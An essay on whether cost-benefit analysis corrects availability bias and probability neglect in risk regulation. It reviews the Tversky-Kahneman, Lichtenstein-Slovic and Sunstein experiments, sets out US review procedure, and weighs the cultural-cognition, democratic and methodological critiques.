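# Cost-benefit analysis as a corrective to availability bias and probability neglect

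## Two biases in judging risk, and how a cost-benefit review works

In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists the good and bad effects of a proposed measure, quantifies them as far as possible, usually in money, and compares the totals. Governments use the method for public works and for rules on health, safety and the environment, and its defenders have mostly justified it on grounds of efficiency. Since the 1990s some American scholars have added a justification from psychology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the economist Timur Kuran and Stephen Breyer, a judge who later sat on the US Supreme Court, argue that people misjudge danger in predictable ways, that these mistakes enter law through public alarm, and that cost-benefit analysis can correct them. Critics answer that people's fears often reflect values the analysis leaves out, or that the analysis has distortions of its own.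 The dispute is harder to settle for harms that have never happened, because there is no record to count from. A current example is AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI systems on the scale of mass death or human extinction.

The psychological argument rests mainly on two errors. The first is availability bias, the error people make when easily recalled examples are a poor guide to how common something is. It comes from a shortcut that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The shortcut often works because common things are usually easier to remember. But famous or vivid things are also easy to remember, even when they are rare.

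In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) described a different error, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. Suppose someone cancels a flight after seeing news of a plane crash. If he now believes that crashes are common, availability has distorted his estimate. If he agrees that the risk is tiny and takes the train anyway, his estimate may be accurate, but he is not using it. Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to tell which error is behind someone's behaviour, because a vivid picture of disaster can produce both. An experimenter can separate them by asking one group to estimate a frequency, and telling another group the probability and asking what they would pay to avoid the risk.

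### Experiments on availability

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people judged first place more common for most of the letters. The median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Words that begin with K are easier to recall than words with K in third place. Offering money for accuracy in a variant of the experiment made no difference.

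Subjects may instead have reasoned that consonants tend to begin words, regardless of which words came to mind. That is right in general but wrong about these five. By the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first. Their experiment with names is less open to this objection, because they compiled the lists themselves. Subjects heard 39 names, one every two seconds. Each list mixed 19 famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor, with 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 subjects who then judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 subjects, who tried to write down the names, also remembered the famous ones better, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

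In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, using 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes with known US statistics. They tested 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered among the best-informed citizens in town. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students picked strokes. More than half of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about twenty times as many. Overall, the League members did only a little better than the students, choosing correctly 77 per cent of the time against 71 per cent. Still, people could generally pick out the more common cause when it was at least twice as common as the other.

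In a later experiment, the researchers told one group of students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the annual deaths from each of the other 40 causes. The table gives some of the estimates, averaged over the 39 students whose responses the researchers kept. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme answers.

| Cause of death | Actual US deaths per year | Average estimate |
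|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Most of the subjects' error came from compressing the scale. They overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, with the switch at around 800 deaths a year. This has little to do with vividness. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern and looked at which causes sat above or below it. The estimate for homicide was about twice what the curve predicts for a cause of that frequency, and the estimate for diabetes was about a third. Sunstein's summary of the study in *The Laws of Fear* (2001) includes homicide and cancer among the causes people overestimate, but the subjects' figure for homicide was less than half the true one. They overestimated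 homicide only relative to other causes that kill about as many people.

To find the source of these departures, the researchers went through 184 days of the local newspaper. Homicide killed 23 per cent fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. For the direct estimates, the number of reported deaths predicted the departures from the curve better than any other single measure the researchers tried, with a correlation of a little under 0.6. That fits the availability account, though a correlation with one town's paper can't show that the coverage caused the mistakes. Explaining the bias to people and asking them to avoid it did not help, which is relevant to the later experiments on whether calculation corrects judgement.

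People behave similarly outside the laboratory. Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's work, notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade. He doesn't call this irrational, because recent events can be a reasonable guide for people with little information. He worries about what happens when officials respond to such judgements, and when people pass them on to each other until the belief becomes self-reinforcing, a process he and Kuran call an availability cascade.

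### Experiments on probability neglect

In the best-known demonstration of probability neglect, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. For some people the outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The researchers told each person that the chance was 1, 99 or 100 per cent. The median payment to avoid the loss rose from $1 at a 1 per cent chance to $18 at 99 per cent, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

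The researchers stated the odds, so a mistaken estimate of likelihood can't explain the difference. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of it should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered seventy times that. However, the payments were hypothetical and an electric shock is an odd thing to price, so the exact amounts aren't very reliable, and the contrast between the two outcomes is more informative.

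Sunstein tried a version closer to actual policy, with questions based on a choice the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then faced about arsenic in drinking water. He randomly divided 83 University of Chicago law students into four groups and asked for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Half of the students read a plain description, and the other half read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The students chose one of seven amounts: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more.

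| Cancer risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

Sunstein had predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter in the plain groups and make little or no difference in the gruesome ones. The mean rose by 173 per cent with the plain description and by 81 per cent with the gruesome one, which is in the direction he predicted. But he reports that the difference between those increases was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of the gruesome wording alone. That isn't surprising with about twenty students in each group. The percentages also somewhat overstate the support for his hypothesis, because the gruesome groups started from a higher mean. In dollars, the increases were nearly the same, at $123 in the plain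 groups and $108 in the gruesome ones.

The medians look more dramatic than the means, since the median for the gruesome cancer stayed at $100 at both levels of risk. Sunstein himself warns against relying on the medians, because students could not choose amounts between $50 and $100 or between $100 and $200. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) summarizes the result without this caution, saying that willingness to pay to remove a vividly described arsenic risk "did not vary" when the risk varied tenfold. In the 2002 figures, this is true of the median but not the mean.

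The arsenic experiment does support a weaker claim that doesn't depend on gruesome wording. The amount people will pay to remove a risk rises much less than the risk does. Across all the students, a risk ten times as large raised the average payment from $103.57 to $220.73, a significant increase but far short of tenfold. Other studies that Sunstein collects had similar results. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, for example, found that people who each considered a single risk would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Most people probably have no feel for such numbers when they see them one at a time, and Sunstein accepts that people can be insensitive to probability without any strong emotion.

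Evidence that emotion makes probability neglect worse comes from other research, including Rottenstreich and Hsee's electric shock experiment and studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues. Sandman's team compared responses to nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly doesn't. People responded the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000. Switching from radon to nuclear waste changed their responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

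Probability neglect can also lead people to ignore a risk instead of panicking, because they sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and disregard any risk they consider safe. When researchers offered insurance against unlikely losses, subjects tended to pay almost nothing if the probability was below some threshold and far more than the expected loss if it was above. In another study that Sunstein cites, people learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance comes to about 1 in 100. One person can sensibly ignore a very small risk, but a regulator is in a different position, since a risk of 1 in 500,000 spread over 200 million people means about 400 expected deaths.

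### The steps of a cost-benefit review

A review starts with a baseline, the analyst's best account of what would happen without the new rule. Suppose 2 million people drink contaminated water, and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance of dying from the contaminant in a given year. Without a rule, about 100 of them will die from it that year. The baseline also has to include changes already under way. If half of the towns are replacing their pipes anyway, the analyst can't count the lives the new pipes will save as a benefit of the rule.

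The analyst then lists the rule's effects relative to that baseline. A real list might include illnesses avoided, monitoring costs, higher water bills and the effects of substitutes for the banned product. In this example, the rule has only two effects. It costs $300 million and lowers the yearly risk of death from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000.

Analysts next estimate the probabilities, usually from accident records, studies of exposed populations and animal tests. The result is often a range. Here the risk falls by 2 in 100,000, which prevents 40 expected deaths among 2 million people.

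To compare deaths with dollars, the analyst needs a dollar value for each death prevented. US agencies have used about $10 million, which they call the value of a statistical life. Analysts infer it from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk, and it is not a price for any identified person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

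The last step is to compare the totals:

2,000,000 people × 0.00002 × $10,000,000 = $400,000,000

The benefit exceeds the $300 million cost by $100 million, so the rule passes. If the contaminant is less potent than the analyst thought, and the rule lowers the risk by only 2 in 1,000,000, it prevents 4 deaths instead of 40. The benefit is then $40 million, and the rule fails by $260 million. The disease and any newspaper photograph of a patient are the same in both cases, so someone reacting to the photograph has no reason to feel differently about the two rules. An analyst has to write down a probability to calculate the benefit, and a tenfold change in that probability changes the benefit tenfold.

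The law students' answers, given without multiplying, imply larger benefits than a cost-benefit calculation does. If 2 million people each paid the students' average of $132.95 to remove a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of the gruesome cancer, they would pay $266 million to prevent two cases. At $10 million per case, treating every case as fatal, the benefit is $20 million. For the 1 in 100,000 risk, with twenty cases, the students' average implies $483 million, while the calculation gives $200 million. A rule costing $250 million would therefore fail a cost-benefit test at either level of risk, but would pass at both if its benefits were based on the students' answers.

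Multiplication mainly corrects probability neglect and does less about availability bias. If the analyst's figure of 2 in 100,000 is a guess influenced by recent headlines, the error carries through to the dollar result. The risk of such an error is limited for causes of death like those in the table above, because an analyst can look up the mortality statistics.

### Who conducts these reviews in the United States

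In the United States, the agency that wants a rule, such as the EPA, writes the analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews it before the agency can issue the rule. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993, sets out the process. It also lets people outside the government request meetings about a rule under review and submit documents, as OMB noted in the Federal Register (2023). The order puts particular emphasis on "economically significant" rules, roughly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, so the $300 million water rule would qualify if the cost fell within a year. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated 19 July, still sorted rules by that test.

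Courts also play a role, because some statutes require an agency to show that a risk is large enough to justify action. Sunstein cites a 1980 case in which a Supreme Court plurality held that the workplace safety regulator had to show a "significant" risk before limiting a toxic substance, and a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court struck down an EPA rule because its costs were out of proportion to its benefits.

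OMB tells agencies how to do the analysis in Circular A-4, first issued in September 2003. According to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026), OMB asks agencies in the 2003 version to identify the market failure that justifies a rule, to focus on benefits and costs to people in the United States, and to report effects abroad separately. Analysis in this tradition counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. The 2003 version also uses a default discount rate of 7 per cent a year, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits.

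The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the main changes in the final text as a default discount rate of 2 per cent and recommendations to weight gains and losses by who receives them and to take a global point of view. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. Cordes, an economist who had peer-reviewed the draft, reports that the government rescinded the new version in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 circular. In February 2026 he still described the 2003 circular as useful guidance.

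For some rules, the choice of version decides whether the rule passes. Suppose the water rule costs $300 million today and, because the cancer develops slowly, prevents its 40 deaths ten years from now. Discounted at 2 per cent a year, the $400 million benefit is worth $328 million today, so the rule passes. At 7 per cent it is worth $203 million, so the rule fails.

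## The objection that public fear expresses values, not mistakes

When the public worries about a risk far more than experts do, Sunstein usually takes the gap as a sign that the public is mistaken. That follows only if both groups mean the same thing by "risk", and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked with Lichtenstein on the causes-of-death study, has long argued that they don't.

### What people count besides deaths

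Slovic's team asked lay groups and experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The lay groups ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it twentieth. Yet when asked how many Americans each item kills in an average year, the lay groups gave their lowest figure for nuclear power, so overestimating those deaths can't explain their alarm. The experts' rankings mostly followed annual deaths. Lay people also gave weight to how much dread a hazard provokes, whether the people exposed consented to it and can control it, and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefit.

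Sunstein describes this objection as the claim that ordinary people have a "rival rationality", and it is easy to defend in some cases. Suppose two factories each cause one expected death a year, but one endangers workers who know the risk and earn extra pay for it, while the other endangers children who live downwind. Someone can want to spend more on protecting the children without making any mistake about the size of the risk.

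Other items on Slovic's list are harder to classify. Many people feel safer driving than flying because they are at the wheel, and if they think this makes the trip safer than it is, they are wrong about a fact. Dread of nuclear power also mixes values with factual beliefs. The people who estimated so few deaths from it in an average year expected enormous numbers in a disastrous one, and that expectation can be right or wrong. Sunstein accepts that concerns such as consent and fairness deserve weight, but he doubts that they account for most of the gap between the public and the experts.

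### Cultural cognition

Slovic later joined the law professors Dan Kahan and Donald Braman and the communication scholar John Gastil in a broader attack. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) reviewed Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, not his 2001 essay with almost the same title, and objected to his proposal to hand decisions about risk to experts as a protection against irrational public fear. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan described Sunstein's view as the "irrational weigher" model, in which people weigh the costs and benefits of a risk badly. Its rival among economists is the "rational weigher" model, in which people generally weigh them well. Kahan's group thinks that on many disputed risks people hardly weigh costs and benefits at all, but judge whether an activity fits their idea of a good society, and that their beliefs about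 its dangers follow from that judgement.

The group calls this cultural cognition. They took their categories from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who sorted people's outlooks on two scales. One runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves, to communitarians, who put collective needs first, and the other from hierarchists, who accept fixed ranks and roles, to egalitarians, who reject them. Individualists tend to dismiss warnings about pollution because the warnings lead to regulation of markets, and hierarchists tend to do so because the warnings suggest that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians, who already distrust industry, find the same warnings easy to believe.

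Kahan and Braman (2006), in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, explain how a value could change a belief about a fact. People resist the uncomfortable thought that something they admire is dangerous. Values also influence emotional reactions to an activity, which affect how harmful it seems. Kahan and Braman put most weight on trust. Hardly anyone can personally check whether contaminated groundwater causes leukaemia, so people rely on those who share their outlook. Within such a group, doubters keep quiet and the majority grows more confident. Kuran had already described this kind of self-censorship, and he and Sunstein partly explain availability cascades by it.

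The evidence comes mainly from surveys. Kahan and Braman report that people's beliefs about unrelated risks cluster, which would be surprising if people disagreed because the science is hard to follow. Someone who believes that gun control doesn't reduce violence is very likely to believe that global warming is no serious threat and that abortion endangers women's health. In a national survey of about 1,800 Americans, Kahan's group found that a person's position on the two scales predicted beliefs about such risks even after controlling for education, income and political ideology. The survey can't show whether the outlook or the belief came first. Some of the statements used to place people on the individualist scale were about government interference, so a link with opinions about regulated risks is partly built in.

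The philosophers Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, add polling on climate change. Half of American adults agreed that human activity was warming the planet, including 15 per cent of conservative Republicans and 79 per cent of liberal Democrats. Careless thinking doesn't explain this gap well. Neither side disagrees with scientists on every subject, as it should if it relied more on mental shortcuts, and the pattern is different on nuclear safety, for example. On the disputed subjects, the people who reason best are the most divided, a finding that Kahan's group went on to test by experiment.

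Many risks don't divide people this way. Christiansen and Hallsson list artificial sweeteners, radiation from mobile phones and, in the United States, genetically modified food. On these risks, people with more scientific knowledge agree more with scientists whatever their outlook, as Sunstein would predict. Christiansen and Hallsson treat cultural cognition as an important class of exceptions to the theory that people err through mental shortcuts. They add that these exceptions make up a large share of the risks on which the public and experts openly disagree, which are the ones a regulator is most likely to hear about. Outlook can influence even experts' judgments. Kahan and Braman cite Slovic's finding that toxicologists' outlooks helped explain whether they trusted animal studies as evidence that a chemical causes cancer in humans.

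### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition results from the limits of human reasoning and is not an alternative to them. People who take their beliefs about a chemical from friends or politics can be as wrong about it as people who take them from a vivid news story. Sunstein had written in *Laws of Fear* that democratic governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders". He still held that officials may not neglect what people value, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

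Kahan and Braman's own account leaves room for this reply because it implies that beliefs shaped by cultural commitments can be mistaken. They describe these commitments as a kind of heuristic that can impede the rational processing of information, and they recommend debiasing, chiefly by presenting evidence so that people can accept it without abandoning their side.

In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, their reply to Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic (2006) still held that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions. But they admitted to "a fair measure of ambivalence" about when such beliefs deserve respect, and said that if they had seemed to claim that democracy means respecting every culturally based belief about risk, however wrong, they had overstated their position. About a decade later, in *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, Kahan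 wrote that Sunstein's reading had become the orthodox one among decision researchers.

The concession does not answer the other charge from Kahan and his colleagues, that Sunstein's plan "borders on incoherence" because a government that overrules public fears on factual grounds also overrules the values behind them. Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that cultural cognition adds much to this charge. Suppose a government adopts the policy a group wants but announces that the group is wrong about the science. If beliefs about facts deserved the same deference as values, the government would have wronged the group even though the group got the policy it wanted. They think the better objection to Sunstein concerns ordinary values, such as how much a life is worth, and whether a cost-benefit analysis measures them properly.

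### Christiansen's two arguments

Christiansen (2018) developed that objection on his own in *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He argues that Sunstein's case from psychology contains two separate arguments, neither of which supports cost-benefit analysis as a whole.

One argument for cost-benefit analysis is that people hold false beliefs about how large risks are and overlook some of the costs of reducing them. An analyst who lists the effects and measures them corrects both errors. Christiansen considers this argument sound, but it supports only the fact-finding part of the method, not putting the effects into dollars. A legislature could read that a water rule would prevent 40 deaths and cost $300 million, and then vote on it without pricing a death.

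The other argument is meant to justify the pricing. Rules in different fields imply very different values for preventing one death, and Sunstein's defenders treat this as an inconsistency that a common price would remove. Christiansen replies that these differences aren't a cognitive error, and he considers two reasons someone might give for calling them one.

One argument against spending much more to prevent some deaths than others is that it defeats the government's own purposes. Suppose an agency spends $100 million to prevent one death from a pesticide when the same money spent on road barriers would prevent ten. If the agency only wants to save as many lives as possible, the barriers are the better choice. But if it also wants to protect people who never agreed to a risk, spending more to control the pesticide can serve its purposes. The other argument is that governments should treat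 like cases alike. That principle doesn't settle the two sides' disagreement over whether a driver and a child who eats contaminated fruit are like cases.

The arsenic experiment described earlier is a useful test of Christiansen's division because the students knew the size of the risk. For the plainly described cancer, their average offers work out to about $71 million per case prevented when the risk was 1 in 1,000,000, but only about $19 million when it was ten times as large. The disease and the wording were the same, and Sunstein had assigned the students at random, so it is hard to see what value could make preventing a case worth nearly four times as much to one group as to the other. But the students had no false belief about the size of the risk either, so probability neglect fits neither half of the division well. Correcting it takes more than measuring the risk, but multiplying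 the risk by a fixed value per death does correct it.

But the multiplication doesn't need the same value for every kind of death. For the 1 in 1,000,000 risk, students who read the gruesome description offered the equivalent of $133 million per case, against $71 million for those who read the plain one. The difference was not statistically significant, but people have a reason to pay more to avoid a worse death. An agency could use one figure for painful cancers and another for sudden accidents, keep each constant as the risk changes, and still correct probability neglect. Christiansen's conclusion therefore still holds, if amended to say that correcting probability neglect requires some pricing.

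Sunstein also argues that a common scale in dollars lets officials compare the cost per life saved under different rules and say whether they intend the differences. The costs he cites vary widely across American rules, and nobody chose most of them. Agencies wrote the rules separately, often after an alarm, and the implied values appeared only when someone divided each rule's cost by the lives it saved. Some of these values may reflect a considered judgement that certain deaths are worse. Christiansen shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

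Using a single price is also a value judgment. An analyst who values every statistical life at $10 million counts the death of an 80-year-old the same as the death of a child. Some people think that is right and others would give more weight to the child, but neither group is making an arithmetic mistake.

Sunstein and Christiansen disagree less than they first seem to, because Sunstein doesn't defend a single price in principle. Christiansen and Hallsson note that he wants valuations to vary with what different people would pay to avoid different risks, and regards the current uniform figure as a practical limitation. They think his approach still leaves some people out. In surveys about public goods such as clean air, many respondents refuse to name a price, offer nothing or give an absurdly high figure, apparently because they object to pricing such things. Researchers typically discard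 these answers.

Sunstein has since tried to bring more of these values into the analysis. Posner and Sunstein (2020) want agencies to count the moral commitments behind people's support for a rule, measured by what people would pay to honour them, even when a concrete harm is hard to identify, as with genetically modified food. For values such as dignity, Sunstein proposed in 2014 that agencies use break-even analysis, which means working out how large the unpriced benefit would have to be to justify the rule. The law professor Jason Marisam, in *Virtue Analysis* (2014), gives the example of a rule with costs of $200 million and measurable benefits of $150 million. The agency would have to say whether the dignity at stake is worth the $50 million difference.

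Marisam likes the idea but points out that Sunstein's examples all use dignity and similar values to raise the benefits of a rule, never its costs. A plan to build wheelchair access in an unspoiled landscape has such values among both its benefits and its costs. He warns that unless the White House settles which values count and how to compare them, a government that favours regulation could find a value to justify any rule, and its successor could find another to block it.

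### The democratic objection

Joseph Biden, then a senator, raised the political version of the objection in July 1994, when he chaired the hearings on Breyer's nomination to the Supreme Court. Breyer had proposed in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that a small group of career officials set priorities among health risks. Biden's opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nomination of Stephen G. Breyer to Be an Associate Justice* (1995), was about judges who would settle legal questions from a purely economic perspective. He said Americans consciously prefer other values, and gave the example of medical spending on people over 80. He thought this spending made no purely economic sense, but Congress and the president supported it because the public valued those lives. Later in the hearings he turned to regulation, and called it presumptuous and elitist to assume that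 people would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis.

Sunstein calls this the populist objection. He answers that a democracy doesn't have to do whatever people demand regardless of the facts, and that citizens probably wouldn't want a government that acted on their uninformed demands. He also says that cost-benefit analysis leaves the decision to elected officials, who can reject its conclusion. Voters can remove those officials if they dislike the result.

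This is a good answer to someone who wants the government to follow opinion polls, but a weaker one to Biden, who doubted that information would change what people wanted. It also depends on how much power the analysis has. If an agency must publish a calculation but may depart from it, the public loses little. But if a White House office can block a rule for failing the cost-benefit test, values left out of the calculation have no effect on that decision unless an elected official intervenes.

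Braman and his co-authors suggested in *Fear of Democracy* that a different argument might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme. When a government regulates guns or pollution, it also appears to endorse one group's idea of a good society over another's. A dry calculation of costs and benefits hides this, and may spare the country a bitter and illiberal fight. They rejected this defence because it separates the law from what people think a good society is. They preferred procedures that let citizens of different outlooks take part and still get the facts right, but admitted that these would be difficult to design.

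### Alarms that produced good laws

Critics also question Sunstein's assumption that laws passed in response to public alarm tend to be bad. In *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, Wilson and Fuchs (2009) defend what they call availability campaigns, in which activists, journalists or companies publicize a striking event to build pressure for a law. They credit such campaigns with the American ban on the pesticide DDT after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, and with the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. They also cite Superfund, the toxic waste cleanup programme that Congress created after residents of Love Canal in New York discovered that their neighbourhood stood on a chemical dump.

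They argue that when nobody has good data on a danger, it is reasonable to judge it by past encounters, and that waiting for scientific certainty can mean waiting indefinitely. They also argue that Congress tends not to act on its own, because legislation has to get past many opponents, and that a campaign puts one problem ahead of the others and gives both parties a reason to cooperate. Kuran and Sunstein had conceded some of this in 1999, when they wrote that cascades can have desirable effects and can draw attention to neglected problems.

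Wilson and Fuchs show that an alarm can lead to a law worth having, but their cases can't show how often it does, since they chose campaigns that they regard as successes. One of these is Love Canal, which Kuran and Sunstein used as a leading example of a harmful cascade. Deciding who is right would require estimating how many people the waste would have harmed and what else the clean-up money could have bought, which is a cost-benefit analysis done after the event. Wilson and Fuchs also accept that people tend to underestimate slow harms, such as industrial emissions and worsening water quality, because they are less memorable. Campaigns can therefore help with the risks people notice while other risks get no campaign.

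### How to tell an error from a value

Both sides accept that governments should respect people's values and that people can be wrong about facts. They disagree about how to tell whether a particular demand for regulation reflects a value or a factual mistake. Sunstein's test is whether people would make the same judgement with full information. People who stop wanting a chemical banned once they learn that it is almost harmless were mistaken about the chemical, while people who still want the ban and can say why are expressing a value.

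Christiansen and Hallsson think that, roughly, a democracy should respond to the preferences people would have if they believed the facts. They say an analyst can often be confident that people would change their view if they knew the facts, but it is much harder to know what they would want instead. Cost-benefit analysis estimates this by combining the correct risk figures with prices from other settings, such as the labour market. That works only if people's values stay the same when their beliefs change, and if someone who takes a risky job for higher pay would put the same price on a risk that a factory imposes on his family. If neither is true, a government that follows public opinion will act on false beliefs, and one that follows the analysis will neglect some real values. Christiansen and Hallsson call this the responsiveness dilemma.

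Kahan and his colleagues predicted that even people who came to see that their outlook had biased their reading of the evidence would mostly keep the same policy preference. Christiansen and Hallsson consider this prediction too strong. They cite experiments by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues in which methods that made people less defensive about evidence also brought opposing sides closer on policy.

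They also question whether a preference always deserves more weight if people still hold it after accepting the facts. Suppose people who dislike industry come to accept that a factory's emissions harm nobody, and still want them restricted. Their preference passes this test, but the reason left for it seems to be hostility to industry. Someone else might accept that the emissions cause serious illness and still oppose any limit. Both preferences are sincere and informed, but a government has little reason to defer to either. A preference based on a different balance between health and cost is more respectable, so the test also needs a judgement about which reasons count.

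The most practical suggestion in this literature is to give real people the facts and see what they then want, in the kind of structured public discussion that Kahan's group recommends. But someone must have the facts to give. Christiansen and Hallsson point out that when scientists can say only that a pesticide's yearly risk of death lies between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 1 million, every figure in that range is compatible with the evidence, and it isn't the scientists' job to choose one. Citizens who insist on the higher figure are not making an error that an expert could correct.

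## The objection that cost-benefit analysis has biases of its own

An analyst who receives a range of estimates still has to choose what to enter in the calculation. She must also decide which harms to count, what to do about harms with no price, and how to treat deaths decades in the future. Sunstein claims that cost-benefit analysis restrains panic over small risks and draws attention to large ones that people ignore. His critics answer that analysts can make each of these choices in a biased way, so formal review moves the bias from public opinion into the calculation. They add that the US system of review is better at blocking regulations than at prompting them.

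### The table of costs per life saved

Much of the early enthusiasm for applying cost-benefit analysis to safety rules came from a 1986 table by John Morrall, an economist at OMB, that listed the cost per life saved of federal rules. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, describes it as the best known of several studies that seemed to show wild inconsistency, with the country spending $100,000 or less to save a life under some rules and tens of millions under others. Sunstein thought that the public's mistakes about risk had influenced these policies.

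In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling showed that some of the rules in Morrall's table had never taken effect. She also showed that Morrall had replaced several agencies' estimates of risk with lower ones of his own and had discounted future deaths as if they were money. Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman repeated the objection to discounting in their later book *Priceless*. They also objected that a cost per life saved makes a rule look wasteful if it mainly prevents non-fatal illness or damage to wildlife.

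Discounting, which could decide whether the water rule passed, also changes a rule's cost per life saved. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion this year and prevents 1,000 fatal cancers twenty years from now. It costs $1 million per life without discounting and $6.7 million at 10 per cent, the rate in Morrall's table. If a rule on car brakes prevents deaths as soon as it takes effect, discounting doesn't change its cost per life. Discounting therefore makes rules about carcinogens look worse beside rules about accidents, and someone who reads the table as evidence of public panic will blame the whole gap on fear of cancer.

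Discounting can't explain the whole spread, however. Tens of millions of dollars is several hundred times $100,000, while twenty years of discounting at 10 per cent accounts for a factor of less than seven. Discounting is also not clearly a mistake, since most people would rather risk a fatal illness in twenty years than tomorrow. Sunstein replied that even if Ackerman and Heinzerling were right, and few existing rules turned out to be wasteful, regulators might still want cost-benefit analysis to improve their decisions. That is reasonable, but it means abandoning the table as evidence of how badly regulators decide without the analysis.

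### Benefits without a number

Another critic of regulation, the economist Robert Hahn, examined 136 rules to see how many passed a cost-benefit test. For dozens of them, he entered a benefit of zero because the agency had given no dollar figure. These included rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and protected farm workers from toxic pesticides. The law professor Richard Parker objected that such rules surely do some good.

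Hahn replied that any number other than zero would be arbitrary, and that using zero gives agencies a reason to produce better figures. He also said that officials should consider the unpriced benefits alongside the total. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, reject each part of this defence. They argue that an incentive to find data is useless where the data don't exist or cost too much to collect, and that an informed guess is easier to justify than zero. They add that if officials may approve a rule because of its unpriced benefits, Hahn can't fault them for doing so.

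To see how common the problem is, Masur and Posner collected all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 through 2013.

| What the agency put a number on | Rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and all benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

Of the rules, 47 had no figure for benefits, and only 20 had none for costs. Costs are usually easier to estimate because they are largely a matter of accounting, while an analyst estimating benefits has to predict how people will behave and price things that nobody sells. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, OMB told Congress in 2025 that 36.7 per cent of 30 major rules it had reviewed in fiscal year 2023 "did not quantify either costs or benefits".

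Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that officials mention unpriced benefits only as a formality and that everyone then forgets them. The law professor Sinden offers a psychological explanation in *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite*, arguing that officials can use a number as a mental shortcut, much as the public uses a vivid image. A dollar total makes a hard decision look easy, and readers without technical training tend to accept the total on faith.

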